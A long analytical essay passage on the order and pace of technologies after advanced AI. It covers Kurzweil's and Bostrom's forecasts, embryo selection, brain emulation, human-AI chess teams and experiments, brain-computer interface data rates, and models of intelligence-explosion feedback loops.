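Even where computers were useful, productivity in the wider economy was slow to pick up. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, as offices filled with computers. Growth then rose to nearly 3% a year for about a decade before falling back.

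In 1990, the economic historian Paul David compared the slow gains from computers with those from electricity. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories saw their large gains only in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work, which often meant waiting for old buildings and equipment to wear out. A similar delay would support the view that the singularity's stages would be spaced apart, since a powerful information technology would arrive before its effects elsewhere.

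### Where a cheap check exists

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI can enable progress on a bottleneck that is clearly defined and has existing data. The older cases suggest a third condition, an easy and trustworthy way to check results. A chip designer can test a circuit in software before anyone makes it. A genome assembly program can compare its result with the distances between paired reads, and CASP gave protein researchers a blind test every two years. Drug researchers only reach the decisive test, in patients, after years of work, and most candidate drugs fail it.

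How much computing helps also depends on where the bottleneck is. AlphaFold removed a real obstacle to basic research, but a drug company still has to show that a protein causes a disease, find a molecule that changes the protein safely and run clinical trials. HIV was killing large numbers of people and regulators hurried, but the first drug to block protease, one of the virus's key enzymes, was not approved until 1995, six years after biologists solved the enzyme's structure.

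People can sometimes create a cheap test where none existed. Mead and Conway did so in part by restricting designers to shapes that factories could make reliably, and geneticists are doing it for some rare diseases. For common diseases, Scannell argues that companies have little incentive to pay for better laboratory models, because competitors can copy the approach for free once a trial has shown that it works. In 2018 companies had about 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials, chosen with models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

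## Could nanotechnology or biotechnology come before advanced AI?

Nanotechnology or biotechnology could have come first, and some well-informed people expected one of them to. As of December 2026, AI is well ahead of both. It does a wide range of skilled intellectual work, while nobody has built a molecular assembler or used genetics to make people noticeably cleverer. The arguments for nanotechnology or biotechnology coming first still matter, because some of them are also relevant to whether nanotechnology needs AI.

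### Either could lead to the other

In a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named superintelligence and nanotechnology (meaning mature molecular manufacturing) as the two most important future technologies. He called it an open question which would come first, and believed that either would fairly soon lead to the other.

He said little about how superintelligence would lead to nanotechnology, beyond that it should be able to develop it quickly. The opposite route has more steps:

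1. Assemblers build computers more powerful than a human brain.
2. Programmers use that power to produce intelligence with neural networks or genetic algorithms, perhaps within a few years.
3. If that fails, people copy outstanding human brains into the computers and run them at high speed.

If the software proved very hard and nobody could copy a brain either, superintelligence would have to wait, however good the hardware.

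Bostrom expected nanotechnology alone to bring very fast progress by the standards of 1998 but no singularity, because designing complex machines and medical instruments would still be a huge problem. It would probably take several years before most products were made with nanotechnology. But he thought superintelligence alone might still bring a singularity. Important features of the world could change radically in a very short time, although nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days.

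So an early assembler would refute the claim about order, but much of the claim about cause would still hold. People would have a machine that could build almost anything, but they would still lack enough designs for it.

### The hardware arrived without assemblers

The case that nanotechnology would come first was strongest when computers were much too weak for AI. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) estimates the brain's computing power by multiplying its 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a lower figure, 10¹⁴, by comparing the retina with computer programs that do the same work. The fastest computer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, so it fell short by a factor of about 70 to 70,000, depending on the estimate.

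Bostrom expected ordinary progress in chips to close the gap between 2004 and 2024, and mentioned molecular nanotechnology only as a longer-term possibility. In an October 2005 postscript, he reported that an IBM supercomputer had passed the lower figure. Silicon machines passed the higher one around 2020.

Neural networks then supplied the intelligence, much as in his second step. This was far from obvious in 1998, when Bostrom himself wrote that backpropagation, the usual method of training such networks, worked well only up to a few thousand neurons. Engineers now use it to train far larger ones. The software took about twenty years to catch up with the hardware if Moravec's figure was right, but only a few years if the higher figure was.

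Assemblers might still make far better computers than silicon can. But AI no longer has to wait for them.

### Kurzweil's three revolutions

The best-known rival order is Kurzweil's. *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006), an article in the magazine *The Futurist*, described three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (by which he mainly meant AI). He expected society to feel the full effects of the genetic revolution by 2020. He thought nanotechnology would run about a decade behind biotechnology, though he also expected its effects to be widespread and obvious by the mid to late 2020s. He predicted that tiny robots called nanobots would enter the brain and connect it to machines around 2030.

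Ray Kurzweil asked whether strong AI, which would exceed human thinking, or full nanotechnology would come first. Strong AI could solve any remaining design problems in nanotechnology. Nanotechnology could provide the computers for strong AI, and nanobots could scan human brains in enough detail for programmers to copy how the brain works. He expected each field to help the other, with the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology coming around 2025 and strong AI in 2029.

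Kurzweil put AI last because he thought nanotechnology would provide tools that would help people build it. He still called it the most powerful of the three. He estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second and all human brains together about 10²⁶, and that even genetic engineering would hardly change those totals, while the capacity of machines was growing exponentially. Machines can also pass what they have learned directly to one another, while people have to put it into words. He thought superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled", whereas people could at least try to manage nanotechnology.

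Kurzweil puts nanotechnology only four years before AI, which is close to saying that the technologies advance together. His order is a real alternative to the staged view mainly because he expects AI to use nanotechnology at the decisive moment.

### How the dates turned out

| Kurzweil's forecast in 2006 | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Society feels the full effects of the genetic revolution | 2020 | Mostly missed: DNA sequencing is cheap and mRNA vaccines work, but common diseases remain |
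| Medicine adds more than a year to remaining life expectancy each year | 2021 | Missed |
| Main breakthroughs in nanotechnology | About 2025 | Missed |
| Effects of nanotechnology widespread and obvious | Mid to late 2020s | No sign of it in the molecular sense |
| Strong AI | 2029 | Still open, and much more plausible than it looked in 2006 |
| Nanobots in the brain | About 2030 | Still open, but very unlikely |

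Kurzweil based his nanotechnology dates on a trend in size. He calculated that the working parts of machines were shrinking more than fourfold in each dimension per decade, which would bring most electronics and many mechanical devices below 100 nanometres by the 2020s. Chips did keep shrinking, so nanotechnology in the broad sense arrived, and it helped AI. But Kurzweil noted that these small structures could not yet assemble others like themselves, which he called an essential step. He had no trend line for that step, and parts can keep shrinking for decades without anyone learning to make them build things.

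Kurzweil's forecast for genetics went wrong in a similar way. Kurzweil (2024), in *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible*, puts the cost of sequencing a genome at about $50 million in 2003 and as little as $399 in early 2023. That is about 17 halvings in 20 years, close to the yearly halving he had described. But life expectancy did not rise as he had forecast. In Scientific American's *Reprogramming Biology*, published in July 2006, he expected that within 15 years, by July 2021, medicine would be adding more than a year annually to remaining life expectancy, a threshold called longevity escape velocity. In 2024, according to TIME's *Ray Kurzweil*, he put the current gain at roughly four months a year, a third of what he had forecast. He has since told BBC Science Focus, in *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, that he expects longevity escape velocity between about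 2029 and 2035.

Kurzweil has kept his main dates for AI. In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, he repeats the forecast he first made in 1999, that by 2029 a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, conversing in writing so well that nobody can tell it from a person. He also still expects the singularity in 2045 and writes that we have "kept on schedule" for it.

The nanotechnology dates have moved. The book has nanotechnology "maturing" in the 2030s, and Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* reports that Kurzweil now expects people to master placing individual atoms in about the same decade. The route to long life in the extract starts with AI and biotechnology in the 2020s, followed by AI-controlled medical nanobots in the 2030s and digital copies of the mind in the 2040s.

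In Kurzweil's current account, AI comes before nanobots. AI finds the drugs and steers the nanobots, whereas in 2006 he expected nanobots to help people build AI. Kurzweil was the most prominent supporter of the view that nanotechnology would come first, and he has moved most of the way to the staged view.

Kurzweil rated his own forecasts 86% accurate in 2010, but some independent estimates were much lower, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). Since 2006, he has done well at predicting computing but badly at predicting the technologies that were supposed to arrive alongside it.

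### Two people who expected machines first

Tucker's *The Singularity and Human Destiny* introduced several replies to Kurzweil in *The Futurist*. Hall thought Kurzweil was too conservative about AI, and expected it well before nanotechnology could scan a brain neuron by neuron. By most estimates, powerful enough hardware already existed, though it was expensive. Hall added that programs able to learn for themselves could easily arrive within ten years.

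This was a very good forecast. Neural networks that learned to recognise images began to beat older methods decisively in 2012, and building them did not require scanning a brain with nanobots. Hall was less accurate about the role of neuroscience. The reply also cited brain scanners, which were starting to show how the brain divides its work, but engineers got much further by training simple networks on large amounts of data.

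In the 2009 article for the Foresight Institute, Hall guessed that "real" AI was about a decade away and real nanotechnology a decade beyond that, which meant about 2019 and 2029. The AI of 2019 could not do most skilled work, so the first date was too early by at least several years. The date for nanotechnology is three years away and looks far too early, although laboratories have made some progress. Hall offered both dates as intuition, but they are still a clear early statement of the view that AI will come first, with a gap long enough to count as a stage.

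Hall noticed that nanotechnology and AI had similar histories. Each began with an ambitious vision, attracted money, and then filled up with people working on near-term applications that did little for the vision. The two fields have become less alike since 2009. Products such as image recognition and chatbots paid for larger computers and more general AI, which was the field's original goal. Selling coatings and chips has not paid for assemblers in the same way. This may be part of the reason AI got ahead.

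John Smart, who studies accelerating change, replied to Kurzweil with an argument about biology. In The Futurist's *Technology and Human Enhancement* (2006), he predicted that people would learn to push human abilities to their natural limits in the coming decades, but saw nothing that would take them beyond those limits. Biology seemed to him "too frail, slow, complex, and well defended" for that, both in its molecules and by social custom. He thought that by the time anyone could improve it substantially, people would probably have lost interest because machines would offer something better.

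Events have so far followed the order Smart predicted. His point about complexity also holds up, since a geneticist cannot redesign a body from scratch the way an engineer can redesign a chip. But Smart also wrote that machines were learning to reconfigure our biology. If AI makes the body's complexity manageable, substantial improvements to it could still come later.

### Smarter people as the first stage

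Biology could also provide the first stage, through Vinge's route of improving the human brain. The enhanced people would then develop everything else.

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Bostrom argued that the most attractive path to superintelligent machines might be to enhance human thinking first, for example by genetic engineering, and to improve institutions as well. He expected enhancement to bring the machines sooner, since cleverer people would make faster progress in computer science. The advantage was that more competent people would be in charge when the machines arrived. He did not expect enhancement to help people keep up with the machines, because biological brains have far lower limits.

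The most practical method so far is embryo selection. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and predict traits from many small genetic differences, and the parents can then choose which embryo to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the methods of 2016–2017, put the upper limit at about 9 IQ points for the best of ten embryos. A simple formula gives nearly the same answer:

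gain ≈ 15 × 1.54 × √(0.33 ÷ 2) ≈ 9 points

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and the best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The analysis found that common genetic differences could explain about a third of the variation in intelligence scores, but only about half of that genetic variation occurs among embryos from the same parents. Existing genetic predictors explain less than a third of the variation in scores, so real gains are smaller than these figures imply.

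A small shift in the average greatly increases the number of very high scores. If a whole generation gained 9 points, about six times as many people would score above 145, and many leading researchers might come from that group. This is the best argument for genetics as a first stage, but it depends on nearly everyone taking part. If only one birth in forty used the method, about the share of American births that now begin with IVF, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about 13%.

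In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, though large effects could build up over several generations.

Selecting embryos for intelligence is too slow to overtake AI, because the children have to grow up first and nobody has found a way to speed that up. By 2025, American companies were selling embryo screening that included predictions of intelligence, but the oldest children born after any screening of this broad kind are still young. A child conceived in December 2026 will be about 25 and perhaps starting a research career in 2052, seven years after Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity.

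Iterated embryo selection would avoid part of the wait. A laboratory would turn the chosen embryo's stem cells into eggs or sperm, use them to make new embryos and select again, without waiting for anyone to grow up and have children. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* explains that this would fit several generations of selection into a fraction of the time one person takes to mature, and could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations. The main technical obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Even if biologists overcome it, a person born from the last embryo would still have to grow up and learn a profession.

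Gene editing is not an obvious shortcut to greater intelligence either. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic differences, each with a tiny effect, but the Chinese scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 had targeted a single gene.

If AI had stalled in the 1990s, or if governments now halted it for half a century, genetically enhanced people might well become the first stage. Otherwise, with AI at its present level, they would arrive too late to start the singularity.

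### Copying a brain before understanding one

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain's structure into a computer and running it. The copying depends on tools from nanotechnology and biology, so emulation is another way one of those fields could come first. In his 2005 postscript to *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom suggested that mature molecular nanotechnology could make emulation possible. A copy on a fast computer would at first think just like the original person but much faster, and programmers might then improve its design.

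By 2014 Bostrom was describing a method that needs no nanotechnology. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph them with microscopes. Software would map the connections between neurons, combine that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a very powerful computer. He thought this would require very sophisticated tools but no deep new theory.

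Emulations would be information technology, so information technology would still come first if they arrived before AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, explains that a second transition, to AI, might then follow. That transition should be less explosive, because emulations would already be numerous and fast.

Researchers are still a long way from emulating a human brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes progress from the first complete wiring diagram of a worm's brain to one of an adult fruit fly's brain and another of part of a mouse's visual cortex. A human brain has roughly a million times as many neurons as a fly's. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimated in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. They consider faithful emulation of brains with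 under a million neurons increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade.

Cost is one obstacle. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the price of mapping a neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. Even at $1, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $86 billion. A wiring map also does not show how the neurons behave, so researchers need recordings of brain activity too. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes a widening gap between the size of the brains they can map and their ability to record activity across them.

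Bostrom expected work on brain emulation to produce brain-inspired AI before it produced a good copy of a person. AI came even more directly, from networks that only loosely resemble the brain, and it may now make emulation affordable. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to check the traced connections would cost another $7–21 billion. More than 95% of the total would go to human checking, which is the kind of work AI could take over.

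## Would the first stage be AI alone or people joined to machines?

As of December 2026, the first stage looks much more like AI under human direction than like people joined to machines. People type or talk to AI systems, which do a growing share of the thinking. The alternative is intelligence amplification, most literally through cyborg methods, in which an implant or other close link would join a brain to a computer so tightly that they worked as one mind.

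Either AI alone or people joined to machines could be the first stage, since both could raise our ability to handle complexity. A person joined to a machine can do whatever the machine does badly, but this is an advantage only while the machine still does something important badly.

### The case for a merger

In 1993 Vinge argued that amplifying human intelligence was probably the easier route, because the hardest problems of building a mind are already solved in people. Adding to people ought to be simpler than working out what they are and then building machines to match. He thought amplification was already happening, mostly unnoticed, whenever people got better access to information. He wrote that even then, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

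The philosopher Max More also thought in 1998 that superintelligence would most likely come from integrating people and machines better. He expected this kind of superintelligence to spread quickly, and he thought billions of enhanced people working in ordinary companies would change the world more than one brilliant machine could. However, he expected a surge in progress rather than a singularity.

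Kyle Munkittrick made a fuller case for people joined to machines in 2011, on a blog of the science magazine Discover. He compared people and computers to the right and left halves of the brain, as popular psychology describes them. In his view, people were better at abstraction, invention and imagination, and computers were better at calculation, data analysis and recall. He argued that smartphones already added to the "left" half, and that better interfaces would bring it closer until neither an observer nor the person could tell where the brain ended and the computer began. Engineers would not have to reproduce imagination, which nobody understood well, because the person would supply it. Munkittrick expected no sudden takeoff, since interfaces improve in small steps and no enhanced person would get far ahead of the rest.

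Munkittrick relied on two premises. The first was that computers could not think creatively or abstractly, and that there was little point in building them to do what people already do well. He invited correction on the first part, and the mathematical discoveries of 2026 have shown that he was wrong. The second premise was that a person with a computer plays far better chess than either alone, which was reasonable to believe in 2011 but is no longer true.

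Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be the safer option, since people would take part in the change, but by the end of his 1993 essay he was no longer sure. A reader of his draft had pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has made people treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder. Vinge (2010) still doubted that extreme amplification would be especially safe if it came abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but he allowed that it could come gradually.

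### What happened to the chess teams

In 1993 Vinge proposed letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments. Organisers in Spain staged such events for leading players from 1998. A larger series of "freestyle" tournaments ran from 2005 to 2008 and was open to people, programs and human-computer teams, which players call centaurs.

The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) quotes former world champion Garry Kasparov's account of the famous 2005 tournament. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop. But two American amateurs running three computers at once won the tournament, beating grandmasters who knew more about chess and rivals with more computing power. Kasparov concluded that a good process mattered more than a strong player or a strong machine.

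Centaurs kept winning these tournaments, although chess programs were already stronger than any human. Their lead over the programs was modest. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers alone from the same years. Centaurs gave 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move. But when the study ranked performances by the size of their errors, centaurs did slightly worse than the computers.

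By 2014 centaurs had only a small lead over unaided programs. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), the tournament's director reported that after 18 of its 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against programs, lost 13 and drawn 59. They had taken about 56% of the points, a lead of roughly 40 points on chess's Elo rating scale. They scored 65% with white but only 44% with black, so Nickel thought their advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening. One private program on very powerful hardware had an even score against them. The human partners could compare several programs and steer towards positions that suited them, but they also lost time and made operating mistakes.

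The humans were also contributing less and less to the play. Krakowski and colleagues (2023) followed 112 players through conventional, centaur and computer-only tournaments up to 2017. In conventional games, a player rated about 180 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, the player's own rating did not predict wins, though higher-rated players lost slightly less often. Draws rose from 39% of conventional games to 54% of centaur games and 77% of computer-only games.

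Later evidence comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use programs. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), the new world champion reported that strong events now regularly ended without a win. Edwards had won the title with only two wins, one of them because of a clerical error. In another game he saw a slow plan that he believed the programs had missed, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50.

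The economist Tyler Cowen once promoted centaurs, teams of a human and a chess program, as a model for future work. In Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), he wrote that programs had for years been too strong for the idea to make sense. The human had often been there to choose between programs when they disagreed, and now a program made that choice too.

*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposts a comment in which the essayist Gwern estimated that the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and at most a year in the board game Go. Another commenter objected that nobody can generalise from games with fixed rules and complete information to everything people do. Gwern fairly replied that, in that case, Cowen and Kasparov should not have generalised from chess either. Munkittrick can no longer use chess as evidence that people will remain useful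 partners in science, though the decline of centaurs does not prove that they will become useless.

A weaker partner may still contribute useful ideas. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) simulated teams of two programs, one trained to play like a strong human amateur and the other trained only by playing itself. When the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. With partners of about equal strength, scoring 40% and 35% on their own, a manager trained to recognise each partner's strengths raised the team's score to 54%. An idealised manager that could simulate the rest of the game reached 80%. As the machine partner grew stronger, the idealised manager still found a few moves where the human-like partner was right, but the practical managers could not identify them and stopped producing any gain.

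### People and AI in experiments

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, point out that when AI improves a person's chess, this does not show that the pair plays better than the AI alone. People often confuse these two claims outside chess as well. A doctor who diagnoses better with AI may still diagnose worse than the AI would alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, made both comparisons. They combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. This gave 370 effect sizes, which they expressed as Hedges' g:

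g ≈ (team's average − comparison's average) ÷ standard deviation

A g of 0.5 therefore means that the team did better by half the typical spread in scores.

| Human-AI team compared with | g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better one, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better one, in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The better one, where people beat AI | +0.46 |
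| The better one, where AI beat people | −0.54 |

On average, AI helped people, but whichever of the two was stronger would have done better alone. Participants chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or image, in creation tasks. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, so the gain there could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably was not.

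Two tasks from one of the studies suggest why relative strength matters so much. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. In more than 95% of the combinations they studied, a human made the final decision.

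If this explanation is right, better AI will turn more and more bird tasks into hotel-review tasks. The newest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), who had AI agents repeat the earlier analysis on experiments with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. The October 2026 results cover 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), though only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. The human checks on the agents' work were small, but the results closely match the earlier pattern, and the two analyses share almost no studies.

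The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Other features of those experiments might explain this, but dividing the work could plausibly help, because a person doing a separate part has fewer chances to overrule an AI that performs better.

These experiments leave out the tasks that matter most to the staged view, those that neither people nor AI can do alone. Designing a molecular factory, for example, might be such a task. The 2024 analysis excluded these tasks, and the 2026 analysis excluded tasks that people could not do alone. The experiments are therefore good evidence against keeping a person as the final judge of work that AI already does better, but they provide little evidence about joint work on problems that neither can solve alone.

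### Reading signals from a brain

Perhaps the teams did poorly because people and machines communicate too slowly, through screens and keyboards. A brain-computer interface would connect them more directly.

When a nerve cell fires, it produces a tiny pulse of voltage that a nearby electrode can detect. Software counts the pulses at each electrode many times a second. To train it, a paralysed person imagines moving a hand in directions shown on a screen, and the software learns which patterns of pulses go with which direction. It can then decode new patterns, turning them into movements of a cursor. Other systems decode attempts to speak, using a language model to choose the most likely words. Electrodes inside the brain pick up more detail than those on its surface or in a blood vessel, but the surgery is riskier.

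Engineers measure such a link by how much information it carries:

bits per second = bits per choice × (correct choices − wrong choices) ÷ seconds

Picking one square out of 1,024 conveys 10 bits. Someone who makes 50 correct picks and 2 wrong ones in a minute therefore achieves 8 bits per second.

Neuralink reported about the same figure for its first patient, who received an implant with 1,024 electrodes in January 2024. The company's engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Neuralink had 21 people in its trials by January 2026. Synchron, which threads a device with 16 electrodes through a vein, had tested it in ten people in Australia and the United States by 2025. In China, a Beijing group had placed implants on the surface of three patients' brains by the end of March 2025, and a Shanghai team began a trial of electrodes inside the brain that month.

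Paradromics reported a data rate of more than 200 bits per second in 2025, but in sheep. It played tones to the animals and decoded them from the part of the brain that handles hearing. American regulators approved the company's first long-term human trial that November. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, raised about $250 million in January 2026 to develop brain links that use molecules and ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes.

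To compare these rates with ordinary communication, we can count each word as 30 bits, assuming six characters per word, including the space, and 5 bits per character, enough to choose among 32 keys. This overstates the information in English, because its letters are partly predictable, but it uses the same measure for every channel.

| Channel | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
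| Cursor, Neuralink's first patient (2024) | 16 | 8 |
| Ordinary typing | 40 | 20 |
| Attempted speech decoded by a Stanford team (2023) | 62 | 31 |
| Ordinary speech | 150 | 75 |
| Vinge's 1993 figure for helping stroke patients | 200 | 100 |
| Vinge's 1993 guess for a link through the optic nerve | 2 million | 1 million |

The Stanford system got about one word in four wrong with a large vocabulary. Even the slowest of these links can be life-changing for someone who cannot speak or move, but a healthy person would do better with a keyboard.

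### Would a faster link help?

Faster links will probably come, but bandwidth does not seem to be the main limit on how much complexity people can handle. A 90,000-word book contains 2.7 million bits on the measure above, so Vinge's optic link could deliver it in under three seconds, but the reader would still need hours to understand it. The eyes already take in far more than a person can think about, and people can keep only a handful of ideas in mind at once.

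Better AI makes the bandwidth between person and machine matter less. Typing 200 words of instructions takes five minutes. If an AI system then works on them for eight hours, an instant link would shorten the whole job by about 1%. A faster link would help more in work that needs constant exchange, such as adjusting a three-dimensional design, where a person can often picture a change more quickly than describe it. Engelbart had something close to this in mind, but with tools that didn't require surgery.

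The more ambitious cyborg proposal is to add mental capacity, such as a larger working memory, rather than just a faster connection. That would require writing complicated information into the brain in a form it could use. Vinge thought that building a high-bandwidth connection in addition to the brain's existing pathways would be "vastly more intractable" than using those pathways, and that pushing a grid of receivers into an adult brain would certainly not work. He suggested giving the grid to animal embryos, so that their brains would grow around it. If people needed the same treatment, the enhanced children would have to grow up before they could do research, as with genetic enhancement.

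### Directing AI without implants

If people can direct AI without being physically connected to it, molecular nanotechnology and radical life extension do not have to wait for brain implants. High-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces might then be one product of the first stage, as in Altman's 2025 sequence.

People and machines could still divide the work much as amplification's supporters imagined. In 2010 Vinge paraphrased the writer David Brin's picture of a merged mind, in which the computer supplies processing power and the organic part supplies desires and goals. A person can give an AI system goals in plain English. Vinge also noted that the human side has only a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow. As AI takes on more of the work, including AI research, such a partnership gradually turns into AI working alone towards goals that people choose.

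People may keep control of some steps that AI does better. Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation. In chess, people had little need to understand the winning moves, so dropping the human partner did little harm. But a mistake in a drug or a molecular machine could do great harm, so people will want to check the design before anyone makes it.

Having people check AI's work could limit how quickly the later technologies arrive. Suppose AI produces 1,000 designs a day for parts of a molecular machine, and an engineer needs an hour to review each one. Then 125 engineers working eight hours a day could keep up. If the AI became ten times faster, keeping up would take 1,250 engineers, unless AI did most of the checking.

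## How fast could the first stage run?

Guesses about how long the first stage would take range from a human generation to a fraction of a second. The claim that the stages would be spaced apart depends on this length. If AI went from helping researchers to far surpassing them over a weekend, people would have no time to notice a first stage before the rest began.

The best evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at one leading company. That could be the start of a much larger speedup. But each new model takes months to train, and while that remains true, the first stage should last at least a year or two.

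### A slow phase and a runaway

In a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, Yudkowsky divided the singularity into two phases and thought the slow one could last a generation. The slow phase starts when some mind surpasses people in at least one area. Better minds then build better technology, which produces better minds. Wealth tends to rise, societies come under strain, and war fought with nanotechnology becomes a threat.

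The runaway starts when these enhanced minds write a program that can improve itself. He expected them to write it in less than a year, and the runaway to take perhaps a fraction of a second, even if the program started far below human level.

Yudkowsky's phases do not match the staged view. Nanotechnology is already dangerous in his slow phase, so a technology that the staged view places later could arrive before the runaway. He also thought people might skip the slow phase by building the self-improving program directly.

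Hanson examined the reasoning behind such a runaway in the same year. People imagine an engineer that makes itself 1% smarter, then does so again and again, with each improvement as hard as the last. If the first improvement takes a week, each later one takes about 1% less time than the one before, and infinitely many of them take only 101 weeks in total. Hanson objected that the easiest improvements come first, just as schools teach the most valuable ideas first. If each improvement is 2% harder than the last and the engineer is only 1% faster, progress slows down instead.

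### Three loops with different delays

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill split the process into three feedback loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods that produce the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips for the next AI to run on. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and do everything needed to supply them, including mining.

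| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about three months | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and making the chips, many months | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building new factories, years | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

The last column measures effective computing power, which treats more efficient software as if it were extra hardware. The chances are rough guesses for each loop on its own. They assume that AI already does all the work in the loop and that regulation or conflict does not interfere.

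The slowest feedback loop, in which robots build more robots, is the most likely to keep accelerating. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, so any improvement in their design makes growth accelerate. Software research may not accelerate in the same way, because the next idea may be much harder to find than the last.

Only the software loop could run on the chips and factories that already exist. Forethought counts chip technology as thinking work, but chip engineers still need physical experiments, and a factory has to make the new chips. AI will probably take over software research first, partly because AI companies can collect all the data they need from their own staff. Much of the knowledge of chip research passes from one specialist to another, so it is harder to collect.

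The dependence on factories makes it harder to say where the first stage ends. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, so further progress has to wait for hardware. Molecular nanotechnology would be very useful then, because a machine that could assemble chips from molecules might replace factories that take years to build. A technology produced by the first stage would then help prolong it. Radical life extension would not help in the same way, because keeping researchers alive longer does little when each round of improvement takes months.

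### When the equations reach infinity

The philosopher Toby Ord examines the mathematics of these loops. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that many researchers use:

rate of increase of A = kA^r

Here A measures the capability or efficiency of AI, k is a constant, and r determines how strongly A feeds back into its own growth. If r is 0, A rises in a straight line. If r is 1, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

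If r is 2, an AI twice as capable improves four times as fast. It has twice as far to go to double again, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years. The curve passes every finite level as it approaches the two-year mark, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote. If r is only 1.1, there is still an asymptote, but it comes after about 15 years.

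Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become literally infinite. If an equation has an asymptote at some date, a factor missing from the equation must become dominant before then.

An economic model of research suggests how r could exceed 1:

rate of increase of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its basic productivity. The exponent λ is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and β is larger if ideas become harder to find more quickly. When people do the research, L grows only as fast as they can recruit. When AI does it, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

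rate of increase of A = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent is greater than 1 whenever λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.3. Progress could therefore accelerate even if ideas kept getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found for human research, because the workforce would grow fast enough to compensate. This is the best answer to Hanson's point about easy improvements.

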